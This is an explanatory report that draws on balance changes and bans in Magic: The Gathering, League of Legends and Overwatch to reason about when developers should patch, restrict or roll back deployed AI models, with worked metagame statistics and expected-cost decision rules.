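# When to intervene in a deployed AI model: lessons from balance changes in competitive games

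## Games and AI models that are changed after release

Publishers of competitive games such as *Magic: The Gathering* and *League of Legends* keep changing them for years after release. They track which cards or characters people choose and how often those win, and they weaken or ban any that spoil the game. Companies that run AI models can also change them after release. When a chatbot runs on computers its developer controls, the developer can retrain it, give it new instructions, close it to some users or restore an earlier version.

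Game publishers and AI developers are both *stewards*, meaning that they can change a system that other people depend on. Those people make up the system's *ecosystem*, which includes some who never use the system themselves, such as a teacher marking essays that a chatbot wrote. Stewards look for *distortion*, a lasting change in which one component narrows or worsens the options of the rest in a way they cannot correct by adapting. A strong new card is not a distortion if everybody learns to beat it within a month.

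### Magic: The Gathering

Magic is a card game, usually for two players, that Wizards of the Coast has published since 1993. Each player builds a deck from a pool of tens of thousands of different cards, and much of the skill is in choosing the cards. According to Wizards of the Coast's *Banned and Restricted Lists*, the company spends hundreds of hours testing sets before release but still finds it nearly impossible to foresee how new cards will interact with old ones.

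The public can find problems in an afternoon that testers missed in months, because it plays far more games. A game of Magic in Standard, the format for recent cards, lasts about twenty minutes by Wizards of the Coast's estimate. Five hundred hours of testing therefore allows roughly 1,500 games, or 15,000 if ten pairs of testers play at once. In late 2021, players were playing millions of matches a day on MTG Arena, one of Magic's online versions, according to Wizards of the Coast's *MTG Arena*.

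Wizards cannot change a card that players already own, so it can only decide which *formats* they may play it in. A format is a set of rules about which cards a deck may contain. Standard drops its six oldest sets once a year, Modern allows cards from 2003 onwards, and Vintage allows cards from the game's whole history. Each format has its own list of banned cards. Wizards banned Badgermole Cub, a creature that can be played early and speeds up the decks that use it, from Standard in August 2026 and from a format named Pioneer that November, but players may still use it in Modern. In Vintage, and in an online format named Timeless, Wizards also *restricts* some cards to one copy per deck.

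Wizards of the Coast has restricted or banned cards in *Magic: The Gathering* for nearly as long as the game has existed. MTG Wiki's *Banned and restricted cards/Timeline* dates the first list to January 1994, a year before formats existed. It restricted nineteen cards, and Wizards removed two of them a month later. For 2026, the company planned seven dates for announcing changes, according to Star City Games' *Weekly MTG Stream Reveals Seven Tentative Banned And Restricted Dates In 2026*. The changes in Wizards' *Banned and Restricted Announcement* of November 30, 2026 ranged from four bans and one unbanning in Pioneer to none in Standard, with two bans in Modern and one restriction in Timeless.

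Online play gives Wizards match data and the ability to edit cards, neither of which it gets from paper play. MTG Arena and the older Magic Online record every match. In December 2021 Wizards launched Alchemy, a format available only on MTG Arena, in which it can rewrite cards that prove too strong. It leaves the printed card unchanged and makes a separate digital version with "A-" in front of the name. Standard players continue to use the original.

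### League of Legends

League of Legends is an online game from Riot Games in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one *champion*, a character with its own abilities. The game had 148 champions when GamesIndustry.biz published *League of Legends*, an interview with Riot design manager John Frank, and it has more now. Everyone plays the version that Riot currently runs, so a change to a champion applies to every player.

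Riot Games changes *League of Legends* on a regular schedule. Its *Patch Schedule* listed 24 patches for 2025, most of them two weeks apart, and Xu's *LoL Patch Schedule for 2026* counted 24 for 2026. Many of the changes are small edits to numbers. The November 2026 patch raised the health of the bear that the champion Annie summons from 1,150 points to 1,275 at the bottom of its range, and from 3,500 to 4,000 at the top (Kicevski, 2026, *League of Legends Patch 26.23 Will Bring Back the Winter Map*). A change like this, which makes something stronger, is called a *buff*.

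Since 2019, Riot has used a written framework to choose which champions to change, according to its *Balance Blog Collection*. The original version, published on the company's developer blog in */dev* (2019), separates players into four groups: ordinary players, the top 10%, the top 0.1%, and professionals in the leading leagues. The split matters because a champion that beginners can barely control may be too strong when experts play it, and a single average over all players would hide both facts.

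League players also have their own remedy. Before a match, each player can ban a champion, which neither team can then pick (Esports Legal News, *Champion Select*). Riot Games' */dev* (2017) introduced a system for ordinary matches in which all ten players choose their bans at the same time, so both teams may ban the same champion. Professional teams instead ban and pick in stages (six bans, six picks, four more bans, four more picks), which rewards planning. In both systems, a ban lasts for one match. The bans also give Riot a running count of which champions people would rather not face.

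### The vocabulary of balance

The *metagame* is the mix of strategies that players currently choose, and how each fares against the others. It changes because players respond to one another. In the summer of 2026, decks that cast many spells in a turn were common in Historic, another of Magic's online formats, so more people started playing decks built around High Noon, a card that limits each player to one spell a turn. Dave Finseth describes this shift in the Historic section of the announcement *Banned and Restricted August 10, 2026* (Klomparens and Klomparens, 2026).

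A strategy's *win rate* is the share of its matches that it wins. Selesnya Offense, a Standard deck built around Badgermole Cub, was winning over 57 percent of its matches on MTG Arena when Wizards banned the card. An advantage of seven points above even adds up over the many rounds of a tournament. GamesIndustry.biz similarly describes League as a game where a few percentage points can separate dominance from underperformance.

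*Play rate* is the share of players or matches using a strategy. A fast deck named Izzet Prowess made up 30.5 percent of the field on the first day of the spring 2026 Pro Tour, according to *Banned and Restricted May 18, 2026* (Klomparens, 2026). The deck's results were middling, and Wizards made no changes to Standard.

How often a deck is played affects its overall win rate, which can mislead. When two players bring the same deck (a *mirror match*), one wins and the other loses, so the deck's win rate in those matches is 50 percent regardless of its strength. Suppose a deck beats everything else 60 percent of the time and 30 percent of players bring it. With random pairing, 30 percent of its matches are mirrors, and its overall win rate is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 60 = 57 percent. If 60 percent of players brought it, its win rate would fall to 54 percent, even though the deck would be just as strong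 and far more of a nuisance. Analysts therefore often prefer the *non-mirror win rate*, which excludes mirror matches.

In League, where players can ban champions as well as pick them, Riot also looks at *presence*, the share of matches in which a champion is picked or banned. A champion picked in 30 out of 100 matches and banned in another 40 has a presence of 70 percent. Riot relies on this figure at the highest level of play, where there are too few matches for win rates to be reliable and players know very well which champions are strong.

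*Counterplay* is a practical way for others to beat or avoid a strong strategy. High Noon is counterplay against decks that cast many spells. Sometimes counterplay is possible in theory but not worthwhile. Wizards banned Gran-Gran, a creature that takes little mana to play, alongside Badgermole Cub. Opponents needed a spell to destroy Gran-Gran immediately, but the decks that used it had few other creatures, so opponents who included such spells were left holding useless cards for the rest of the game.

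A *nerf* weakens a component without removing it. Faceless Haven, a Magic card that can turn into a creature, originally dealt four points of damage and died after taking three. In Alchemy it deals only three. According to Wizards of the Coast's *Alchemy Rebalancing Philosophy* (2021), creatures that can survive three points of damage now have a good chance of stopping it, which gives slower decks time to find an answer. A *ban* removes the component from permitted play. *Banned and Restricted November 10, 2025* (Klomparens, 2025), for example, removed the card Vivi Ornitier from Standard. In this report, "ban" means removal by the steward, unless the context is a League player's ban before a match.

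### The adjustable parts of a deployed AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, is essentially a set of *weights*, billions of numbers that are set during training and used to turn a user's text into a reply. People use the weights together with a lot of other software, most of which is easier to change than the weights.

A developer retrains a model by giving it new examples or rewarding different answers, which changes its weights. This is the deepest change available and the hardest to target, because the same weights produce every reply. Training a model to flatter people less may also alter how it writes code or talks to someone in distress, so the developer has to test far more than the behaviour it set out to fix.

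The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. A developer can rewrite it in an afternoon, and the new wording takes effect with the next conversation. But it is a weaker tool, because models follow instructions inconsistently and a persistent user can sometimes get a model to ignore them. Businesses that build products on a model also often write their own system prompts, so the model's developer does not control every word.

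*Filters* are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check what a user sends or what the model is about to return, and block some of it. They don't change the model's weights. Their most common fault is blocking harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a filter may block a nurse's question about overdoses because it resembles a question from someone planning one.

Access rules determine who may use the model, for what purposes, and with which features. A developer can bar children, ask for proof of identity before the model answers certain biology questions, or turn off web browsing.

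Finally, the developer chooses which version of the model people use. It can keep earlier weights and return users to them, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o. Many developers also let business customers stay on a fixed, dated version for a time, because a new version can cause problems in software that worked well with the old one.

A *patch* changes a system that stays in service, through new instructions, filters or training. A *restriction* limits who may use a model, what they may use it for, or which features they may use. In Magic, the term has a narrower meaning, which is that a deck may contain only one copy of a card. A *rollback* replaces a deployed version with an earlier one.

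All of this assumes that the developer controls the computers that run the model. Some developers instead publish the weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The developer can release a better version, but it cannot make anyone switch. Anyone with a copy can delete the system prompt, leave out the filters and retrain the weights to undo the developer's safety training. A licence may forbid some of this, but to enforce it the developer has to find the offender and go to court.

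League of Legends resembles a model that the developer hosts, since Riot changes one system and everyone gets the change. A model whose weights have been published is more like a printed Magic card, which Wizards cannot recall. But Wizards can still discourage use of a card by banning it from the tournaments it runs, where most serious players want to use their cards. The developer of a published model usually doesn't run anything comparable that it could ban the model from.

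### The steward's decision

The stewards of games and of hosted AI models must repeatedly decide when to intervene, on what evidence, and how fast. They can make two kinds of mistake. A *false alarm* is an unneeded intervention, which takes away something people valued or had built on. A *miss* is a failure or delay in intervening when it was needed, which lets the damage continue in the meantime. Stewards do not always learn promptly which mistake they have made. Frank says that Riot sometimes overcorrects, and that the team does not know at once whether it has gone too far because the metagame takes a while to shift.

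Drawing lessons for AI from card games and online battles is arguing by analogy. Games are attractive for this purpose because their publishers' decisions are well documented. Wizards has been banning cards since 1994, and both Wizards and Riot explain many of their decisions in public, often with figures, so an outsider can see what they knew and what they did about it. But games and AI models may differ in ways that matter, so each lesson needs testing against what is known about AI before anyone relies on it. For instance, most conversations with a chatbot have no winner, unlike a match of Magic, so anyone who wanted to borrow Riot's use of win rates would first have to define winning for an AI model.

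## Telling a distorting system from a popular one

A component can be popular or strong without being harmful. Decks built around Badgermole Cub made up about 40 percent of the field on the first day of a Standard Pro Tour in early 2026, but they won fewer than half of their matches against other decks. In their February 9 announcement, Klomparens and Klomparens (2026) took this as a sign that the metagame would keep changing, and Wizards banned nothing in Standard. People choose decks for reasons other than strength. They may already own the cards, or the deck may have won last month.

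Strength can also be fleeting. At a Modern Pro Tour in the summer of 2026, a new deck named Eldrazi Trudge won 65 percent of its matches. Klomparens and Klomparens (2026) wrote in August that they would worry if such a win rate lasted, but that Modern decks often have one excellent weekend and then fall out of favour. A deck named Belcher had won a Modern Pro Tour in 2025 and lost both players and win rate afterwards. Wizards left Eldrazi Trudge alone. (In November Wizards of the Coast did ban Malevolent Rumble, one of the deck's cards, in Modern, together with a card that the deck did not use.)

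### The signs of distortion

A popular strategy is more likely to be distorting the game if its win rate stays high as more people adopt it, the variety of other strategies shrinks, and nobody has found a way to counter it.

Win rates normally fall as play rates climb, because opponents start preparing for the strategy. In the spring of 2026, the Colorless Tron deck gained players in Legacy, a format for older cards, but kept winning as often as before. Klomparens and Klomparens (2026) called this "particularly concerning" in the June announcement, and Wizards banned one of the deck's cards. Selesnya Offense had a similar profile in Standard that summer, with the highest win rate and the second-highest play rate.

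Variety shrinks when players must either adopt the strong component or stop competing. Klomparens described this in an announcement about Modern, where most fast and medium-speed decks either adopted two cards, Phlage and Arena of Glory, or almost disappeared. The same announcement made no changes to Standard, although two families of decks dominated it. Six weeks later, Standard had become more diverse without a ban because players had found and tuned several decks that could survive against the two leading families.

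Players had no effective counter to a deck built around Vivi Ornitier that dominated Magic's Standard format in late 2025. The deck made up more than half the field on the second day of two large tournaments, according to Star City Games' *Vivi Ornitier One Of Three Magic Cards Banned In Standard*. Klomparens concluded that players had been unable to adjust and probably never would.

Each of these signs can be harmless on its own. A win rate may stay high for a few weeks because opponents are still learning. Variety may shrink because certain strategies are in fashion. A strategy that opponents cannot interfere with does little harm if it usually loses.

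Counters also have to be practical to use, and those against Gran-Gran were not. Smogon, a community that writes its own rules for competitive Pokémon battles, calls a component "broken" if it is so much better than everything else that skill hardly matters. *Tiering Policy Framework*, by shiloh, includes in this definition components whose only counters are so specialised that a team carrying them would be weak against everyone else. A steward who only checked whether a counter existed would judge such a component safe.

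Win rates and play rates can also fail to reveal a problem, because players may find a character miserable to face even when they beat it half the time. According to League of Legends' *Balance Framework Update*, Riot Games was already looking for ways to limit Yuumi, a champion who heals allies and has little interaction with enemies, before its balance statistics showed a problem with her.

### A toy metagame

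An invented game with three strategies shows why some strong strategies correct themselves and others do not. Rush beats Growth by attacking early, Growth beats Defence by building up in peace, and Defence beats Rush, each 60 percent of the time.

Suppose Rush becomes fashionable and half of all players choose it, while a quarter choose Growth and a quarter choose Defence. Under random pairing, Defence now wins 0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 40 = 52.5 percent of its matches, Rush wins 50 percent and Growth wins 47.5 percent. Players who want to win switch to Defence. Once Defence is the most common, Growth does best, and players switch again. The steward doesn't need to intervene, because no strategy stays ahead for long.

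Suppose the game also had a fourth strategy, Hybrid, which beats each of the other three 55 percent of the time. Its best match-up is weaker than the 60 percent that each of the others has against one opponent, but it has no bad match-up, so when it becomes popular, players can't switch to a strategy that beats it. If the other three are equally common, Hybrid's overall win rate is five points above theirs, however many people play it. Once half of all players have chosen Hybrid, none of the other three can have a higher win rate than Hybrid, whatever the mix among them.

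The toy game assumes that match-ups never change, but real players rebuild their decks to beat the leading deck, which can turn a 45 percent match-up into a 55 percent one. Badgermole Cub's opponents did this for months. A steward therefore cannot recognise a Hybrid from one week's match-up table and has to find out whether players can improve their results against the leading deck.

### Why the overall win rate hides a takeover

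A deck's win rate in mirror matches is 50 percent, so a deck that makes up half the field and wins 57 percent of its non-mirror matches has an overall win rate of only 53.5 percent (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 57).

A deck's overall win rate can fall because opponents are learning to beat it, which is a real correction, or because the deck is meeting itself more often, since these mirror matches average 50 percent. Only a falling non-mirror win rate indicates a real correction. An analyst can calculate that rate from the overall win rate and the play rate by removing the mirror matches. For a deck with a 53.5 percent overall win rate and a 50 percent play rate, the non-mirror win rate is (53.5 − 0.5 × 50) ÷ 0.5 = 57 percent.

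Variety needs a separate measure, and a common one is to square each strategy's share of the field, add the squares and divide one by the total. Shares of 50, 20, 20 and 10 percent give 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 2.9 *effective strategies*, while four equal shares give 4. Squaring gives large shares the most weight, so a dozen strategies that hardly anyone plays barely raise the result.

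Applied to the toy game, with the other three strategies always equally common, the measures look like this as Hybrid spreads:

| Hybrid's share | Hybrid's overall win rate | Hybrid's non-mirror win rate | Each rival's overall win rate | Effective strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 53.75% | 55% | 48.75% | 4.0 |
| 55% | 52.25% | 55% | 47.25% | 2.7 |
| 85% | 50.75% | 55% | 45.75% | 1.4 |

The overall win rate moves towards 50 percent, as if the problem were going away, while the number of effective strategies collapses.

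The effective number measures what people play, not what would work if they played it. *Top-D Diversity*, described in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), counts the options whose win rates are within a tolerable gap of the best option's. With a tolerance of four points, the toy game has only one such option in every row of the table, including the first, where all four strategies are equally popular. This count can therefore give an earlier warning, but it requires reliable win rates for strategies that few people use.

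Riot has published a similar count. In mid-2020 it considered 98 percent of League's champions viable for at least one of its four groups of players, but only 30 percent viable for its elite group and 36 percent for professionals. Riot was setting targets for each group because a champion who suits only beginners doesn't add variety among experts.

The result also depends on what the analyst counts. In August 2026 the Magic card The Fantasticar appeared in more than a dozen kinds of Legacy deck. Counting only the kinds of deck would have suggested a healthy format and missed how widely this one card was played, which was one of Wizards' reasons for banning it. A widely shared card isn't always a problem, though. In early 2026 many Vintage decks used the creature Lurrus, and Wizards was content because those decks played very differently.

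More variety is not always better either. Under Smogon's policy, the community may remove some threats when a metagame has so many that no team can prepare for them all. *Evolving the Hearthstone Meta* (2019) cites an argument that a game benefits from some bad options, since working out which options are good is part of the fun.

### Looking for the same signs in AI

For an AI model, the obvious equivalent of play rate is the share of people or tasks that use it. Win rate has no obvious equivalent, but the nearest is probably a burden on outsiders that stays high as use spreads, even after they have had time to adjust. Variety could mean the range of ideas, styles or sources in what people publish. Counterplay is whatever outsiders can do about the problem with the time and resources they have. A teacher with twenty students can replace take-home essays with oral exams, but a teacher with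 three hundred probably can't.

Popularity alone is weak evidence that an AI system is distorting, just as it is for a deck in Magic. If a hundred million people use a chatbot to plan dinner, nobody else is worse off.

### Sameness in writing and ideas

Several studies suggest that AI help improves each person's work but makes everyone's work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, summarises them. Doshi and Hauser found that writers who could see a model's ideas produced better stories, but the stories were more alike. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used a model to generate ideas each felt more productive, but as a group they came up with more similar ideas. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI kept the core content but made the writing more uniform and less complex.

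This resembles Hybrid's spread in that each writer gains from using the model and so has no reason to stop, while any loss of variety affects readers in general. But these studies measure the writing of people who used AI. They do not show that AI has narrowed what other writers can write or publish, which the definition of distortion requires.

It is easier to test how similar the models themselves are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, and reported that the answers formed just two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the answers had one dominant idea and many rare ones. Of 750 answers, 80.5 percent compared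 time to a river. The next most common comparison, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4 percent, and the weaver appeared in 13.6 percent. An answer could contain more than one comparison.

Schaeffer and colleagues calculated a variety of 6.23 effective metaphors using an entropy-based formula, which gives rare ideas more weight. The sum of squares used above for decks gives about 3.6 from the same counts. For the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, the entropy formula gives 1.86. A claim that variety has fallen therefore means little unless the earlier and later figures come from the same formula applied to the same kind of answer.

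The evidence for the wider claim that models think alike is weaker. Jiang and colleagues treated two answers as similar if they scored above a threshold on an automatic comparison of meaning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs expressing different ideas also passed the main threshold of 0.8, because they answered the same question in a similar style. The original study's pairs passed two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

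Neither study asked people for metaphors. If people also compare time to a river in four out of five answers, the models are repeating a human habit and have not yet narrowed the range of metaphors.

### Activity on public question sites

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Its activity fell by 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to a study by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues described in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). The drop was largest for the most widely used programming languages, where chatbots have the most material to learn from.

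The mix of questions changed too. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) followed Stack Overflow for 156 weeks after the arrival of generative AI. Basic questions fell from an average of 33.5 percent of the total beforehand to about 6.7 percent, and intermediate questions fell from 53.3 percent to 35.1 percent, so the share of advanced questions rose from about 13 percent to about 58 percent. The number of advanced questions may not have risen, since these figures are shares of the total.

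Whether this is distortion depends on who lost something. A beginner who gets a good answer from a chatbot is no worse off for not posting the question. The loss falls on the next person with the same problem, who would have found a public answer through a search engine, and on volunteers who learned by answering easy questions. If the next person also gets a correct answer from a chatbot, there may be little loss. Judging this would take evidence about how well people without a chatbot can still solve their problems, which a fall in posts doesn't measure.

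The decline is also not universal. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities whose questions a model could answer directly with control communities, before and after ChatGPT's launch. It found no decline and could rule out any larger than 3.4 percent. An earlier study had reported an 8.3 percent drop in Reddit's advice communities. But the 2026 paper's main estimate covers only the period soon after the launch, and these communities' largest swings came later. Reddit may have avoided a decline because people go there for company and opinions as well as facts. If so, Stack Overflow is a poor guide to public discussion in general.

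### A flood of submissions

The clearest case of pressure on an outside institution comes from theoretical computer science. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition in early November 2026. The two previous editions received about 800 each, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The programme committee, which selects the papers, has 99 members, so the number of submissions per member rose from roughly 8 to 17.

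Submissions to two other theory conferences also rose, by 50 percent at SODA and 66 percent at ITCS. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then 60,000 in successive editions.

These counts cover all submissions, and nobody has reported how many of STOC's papers a model wrote. General growth in the field probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because STOC's total had been flat the year before. STOC blames AI tools. Its main complaint is that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the work, which they may then be unable to explain at the conference. Whether the papers are correct is a lesser concern. A doubling of submissions could therefore include many real advances and still overwhelm reviewers.

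STOC responded with new rules. Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Reviewers can now see who wrote each paper, and the organisers publish every submission. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author, visible on screen, explains the work (STOC's *Author Video Instructions*). Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Papers without a video by November 16 counted as withdrawn, so fewer than 1,665 may still be under review.

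The rules are an attempt at counterplay, but they burden authors. If every listed paper came with a video, the videos would total between 555 and 830 hours. Authors who never used AI have to record them too, and they lose the protection of anonymous review. STOC calls the policies experiments. If the committee can choose good papers under them with a tolerable burden, the flood of submissions was a shock that the institution adapted to. If submissions double again and the videos do not help, the case for calling the flood a distortion becomes much stronger.

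### One model's effect and AI's effect

A developer can correct only what its own model contributes, and most of the evidence above concerns AI in general. Suppose one model writes 40 percent of the machine-written papers that a conference receives, and its developer stops it from writing any. If nine in ten of its users switch to a rival model, the total falls by 4 percent. When Wizards banned Badgermole Cub in August 2026, it also banned a card from each of two rival decks so that neither would take over, but an AI developer cannot restrict its competitors' models.

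Comparing models on the same task is one way to separate the two effects. In the test by Schaeffer and colleagues, 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors to choose from, and most of these came from 5 of the 15 models. Models therefore differ in how often they offer a choice, and any developer could copy that behavior. But among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85 percent chose the river, across models from three companies. This looks like a shared tendency, perhaps because the models learned from similar text.

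A developer may still be able to reduce a shared tendency among its own users. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured variety of answers, and a developer could try the same through its system prompt. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model of writers who adapt to a shared assistant to identify conditions under which a personalised assistant preserves differences between them. How much this would help everyone else depends on how many people use that developer's model.

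Another way is to watch what happens when one model changes and the others do not. Stack Overflow's early decline followed the launch of ChatGPT, which had few serious rivals at the time, so it is reasonable to attribute much of the decline to that one product. By 2026 several companies offered models that could answer the same questions, and all of them contribute to the decline in basic questions. STOC's required disclosures could help with its own case if authors name the models they used. If the rise came mostly through one model, that model's developer would have something to fix, but no single developer could reverse a rise spread evenly across models.

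## The costs of acting too early and too late

A steward who sees signs of distortion can rarely be sure of them. Players may be a week away from finding a counter, and a conference's new rules may turn out to work. The steward risks a false alarm if it acts and a miss if it waits, and the two mistakes harm different people.

### What a false alarm costs

Removing a card or a model feature first hurts the people who relied on it. A Magic player may have bought four copies of a card and spent a month learning a deck that needs them. A company may have spent as long building a product on one feature of an AI model. If the developer removes the card or the feature, the player or company loses most of that money and effort.

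A ban also makes players who don't own the card less confident in the cards they do own. Klomparens and Klomparens acknowledged this in February 2026, just after Wizards moved to seven scheduled dates a year for possible changes. They wanted players to buy cards with confidence and worried about "the looming specter of potential bans". Wizards can create that fear without banning anything, so they stressed that a scheduled date did not guarantee a change.

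An early ban also stops players from adapting. If Wizards had banned Badgermole Cub that February, when other decks were beating it, nobody would have found out how long they could keep doing so. A needless ban is therefore hard to recognise afterwards, because the strategy disappears and the game may look healthy, just as it may after a necessary ban.

### What a miss costs

The harm from failing to intervene when needed grows each day, and some of it remains after the problem is fixed. Players who quit a stale game may not return when the publisher fixes it. Similarly, volunteers who stop answering questions on a public website may not come back even if the developer withdraws the chatbot that replaced them.

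Waiting can also make the eventual intervention harder on users. While a dominant card stays legal, more players buy it to compete, so a ban after six months takes the card away from more people than a ban after one. Similarly, a school that redesigns its courses around a chatbot, or a company that stops training people to do the work a model now does, cannot easily do without the AI a year later.

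Wizards decided it had been too slow in 2025. Klomparens and Klomparens wrote that the company had too few chances to act when a format needed it, and that Standard had gone wrong several times, as with the Vivi Ornitier deck, because players lacked good answers to powerful cards. Wizards added dates in 2026, accepting some more anxiety among buyers in exchange for fewer long waits.

### A rule for a single choice

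Suppose first that the steward must act now or never. Let *p* be the probability that the distortion is real. C_early is the cost of intervening when there is no distortion, and C_late is the extra cost of leaving a real distortion alone.

If the steward acts, it makes a mistake only when the distortion is not real, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_early. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_late. Acting is cheaper when *p* × C_late is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_early, which rearranges to:

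*p* > C_early / (C_early + C_late)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the steward should act whenever the probability of a real problem is above 10 percent. If a false alarm is nine times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 90 percent, and if the two are equally harmful, it is 50 percent. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so the steward has to judge how many times worse one mistake is than the other, but doesn't have to measure the harm of either one separately.

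A steward who follows this rule with a low threshold will often intervene needlessly. Suppose there are a hundred cases, each with a 20 percent chance of real distortion, and that a false alarm again carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 9. Intervening in every case produces, on average, 80 false alarms and a total loss of 80, while ignoring every case produces 20 misses and a total loss of 180. Intervening is therefore the better policy, even though four out of five interventions are needless.

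In practice, the eightieth false alarm would probably do more harm than the first, because each one reduces trust. People will also disagree about how the harm of a false alarm compares with that of a miss. A false alarm hurts the owners of a card and a miss hurts their opponents, so each group has a reason to think its own loss is larger.

### When the steward can wait

A steward can usually wait and decide later. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new version of its model is causing distortion. If it is, the version does 100 units of harm a day. A needless rollback would do 400 units of harm, and the developer will know for certain in seven days whether the version is causing distortion.

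Rolling back now has an expected loss of 0.7 × 400 = 280 units. Waiting a week has an expected loss of 0.3 × 7 × 100 = 210, because the harm occurs only if the distortion is real, and after the week the developer will roll back only if it has to. Waiting is therefore better. If the harm were 200 units a day, the expected loss from waiting would be 420, and rolling back at once would be better. The two options are equal at about 133 units a day.

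The earlier formula still works if C_late is the harm done during the wait. At 100 units a day, a seven-day wait does 700 units of harm, so the threshold for acting immediately is 400 / (400 + 700), or about 36 percent. If the developer had to act now or never, and the harm would otherwise continue for 100 days, C_late would be 10,000 and the threshold would be under 4 percent. A developer that can wait should therefore be much surer before it acts immediately.

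This holds only if waiting brings an answer. If the developer knows no more after seven days, it has lost an expected 210 units and still faces the same decision. Real evidence is usually partial and arrives gradually, which is why statisticians have developed sequential tests for data that people check as it comes in.

Irreversible harm is a reason to act sooner. Suppose a real distortion would have a 10 percent chance of causing a permanent loss of 3,000 units during the week, such as the closure of a volunteer-run website. That adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 3,000 = 90 to the expected loss from waiting, bringing it to 300. Rolling back now is then slightly better, even at 100 units a day.

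A reversible measure that does little harm may be better than either option. Suppose the developer can switch off one feature for the week, which does 50 units of harm if there was no distortion and prevents 80 percent of the harm if there was. The expected harm is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 700 = 77 units. At the end of the week, the developer either restores the feature or rolls back the model.

| If the distortion is real | Roll back now | Wait seven days | Switch off the feature for seven days |
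|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units of harm a day | 280 | 210 | 77 |
| 200 units of harm a day | 280 | 420 | 119 |
| 100 units a day and a 10% chance of losing 3,000 for good | 280 | 300 | 95 |

A developer that switches a feature off may lose the data it needs to determine whether the feature was harmful. It could keep the feature on for a small group of users, but any harm would then continue on a smaller scale.

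### How often Wizards reverses its bans

Between August 2011, when Modern became an official Magic format, and May 2026, Wizards banned 67 different cards in Modern and later unbanned 16 of them, or 24 percent. These counts come from MTG Wiki's timeline, which ends in December 2025, and the Magic website Draftsim's list of changes in the following months. Modern is the best format for counting how often Wizards has reversed its bans, because cards never become too old for it and a ban lasts until Wizards lifts it.

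Wizards banned 40 cards in Standard between 2017 and 2025 and reversed only one ban, on Rampaging Ferocidon, after 19 months. Standard cards often leave the format before anyone has a reason to reconsider the ban, so the low number of reversals doesn't mean that Wizards judges Standard better than other formats.

Wizards has banned 67 cards in Modern, 21 of them on the day the format began, when it had little tournament evidence to go on. It has since unbanned 8 of those 21 (38 percent), compared with 8 of the 46 it banned later (17 percent). The age of the bans may explain the whole difference, because Wizards has had the most time to reconsider the oldest ones, so the gap isn't clear evidence that bans made with little data are more often mistaken. Wizards banned another eight cards in the last four months of 2011, after players had started to use the format, and has since unbanned three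 of them. That is also 38 percent, though the groups are small.

A ban that is later reversed may still have been right when it was made. Wizards banned Green Sun's Zenith, a card that fetches a creature from the deck, from the Modern format in September 2011 and unbanned it in December 2024. Wizards published many stronger cards in between, so Green Sun's Zenith could have been too strong for Modern in 2011 and acceptable in 2024. Of the eight cards that Wizards banned after Modern's launch and later unbanned, five had been banned for more than five years and all for at least two.

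The fact that a card is still banned does not prove that Wizards was right to ban it, because nobody can show that the card has become harmless by playing it.

What happens after an unban is better evidence. Wizards has re-banned only one of the 16 Modern cards, Golgari Grave-Troll, which it unbanned in January 2015 and banned again in January 2017. In Pauper, a format for common cards, it unbanned High Tide in March 2025 and banned it again that November. Two of the 16 Modern cards returned only in May 2026, so it is early to judge them. But most of the others have been back for years without a second ban, which suggests that some of the original bans lasted longer than necessary. A ban can be right at first and become a false alarm later if nobody reviews it.

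Even if all 16 bans had been mistakes from the start, that would not show that Wizards bans too readily. A steward that considered a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm would accept a much higher share of needless bans than 24 percent.

### The GOATS period in Overwatch

*Overwatch* is a shooting game from Blizzard Entertainment in which teams, then of six players, fight over objectives. Its characters were divided into tanks, who absorb damage; supports, who mostly heal; and damage dealers. A line-up called GOATS used three tanks, three supports and no damage dealers. Screen Rant's *The Overwatch Role Queue Will Drastically Improve the Game* described it as a nearly unstoppable wall of health that moved slowly towards the objective. Almost all competitive players adopted some version of it.

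Accounts differ on when the GOATS strategy became dominant in the professional Overwatch League. Parrish (2019), in *Overwatch League Stage 4 Week 1 Recap*, dates its dominance to the last stage of the 2018 season. Over.gg (2019) describes a different style of play in that stage and calls GOATS the dominant strategy of the 2019 season, which began in February. GOATS's dominance ended on July 25, 2019, when the league started to require two characters from each role. It had lasted at least five months, and by Parrish's account more than a year.

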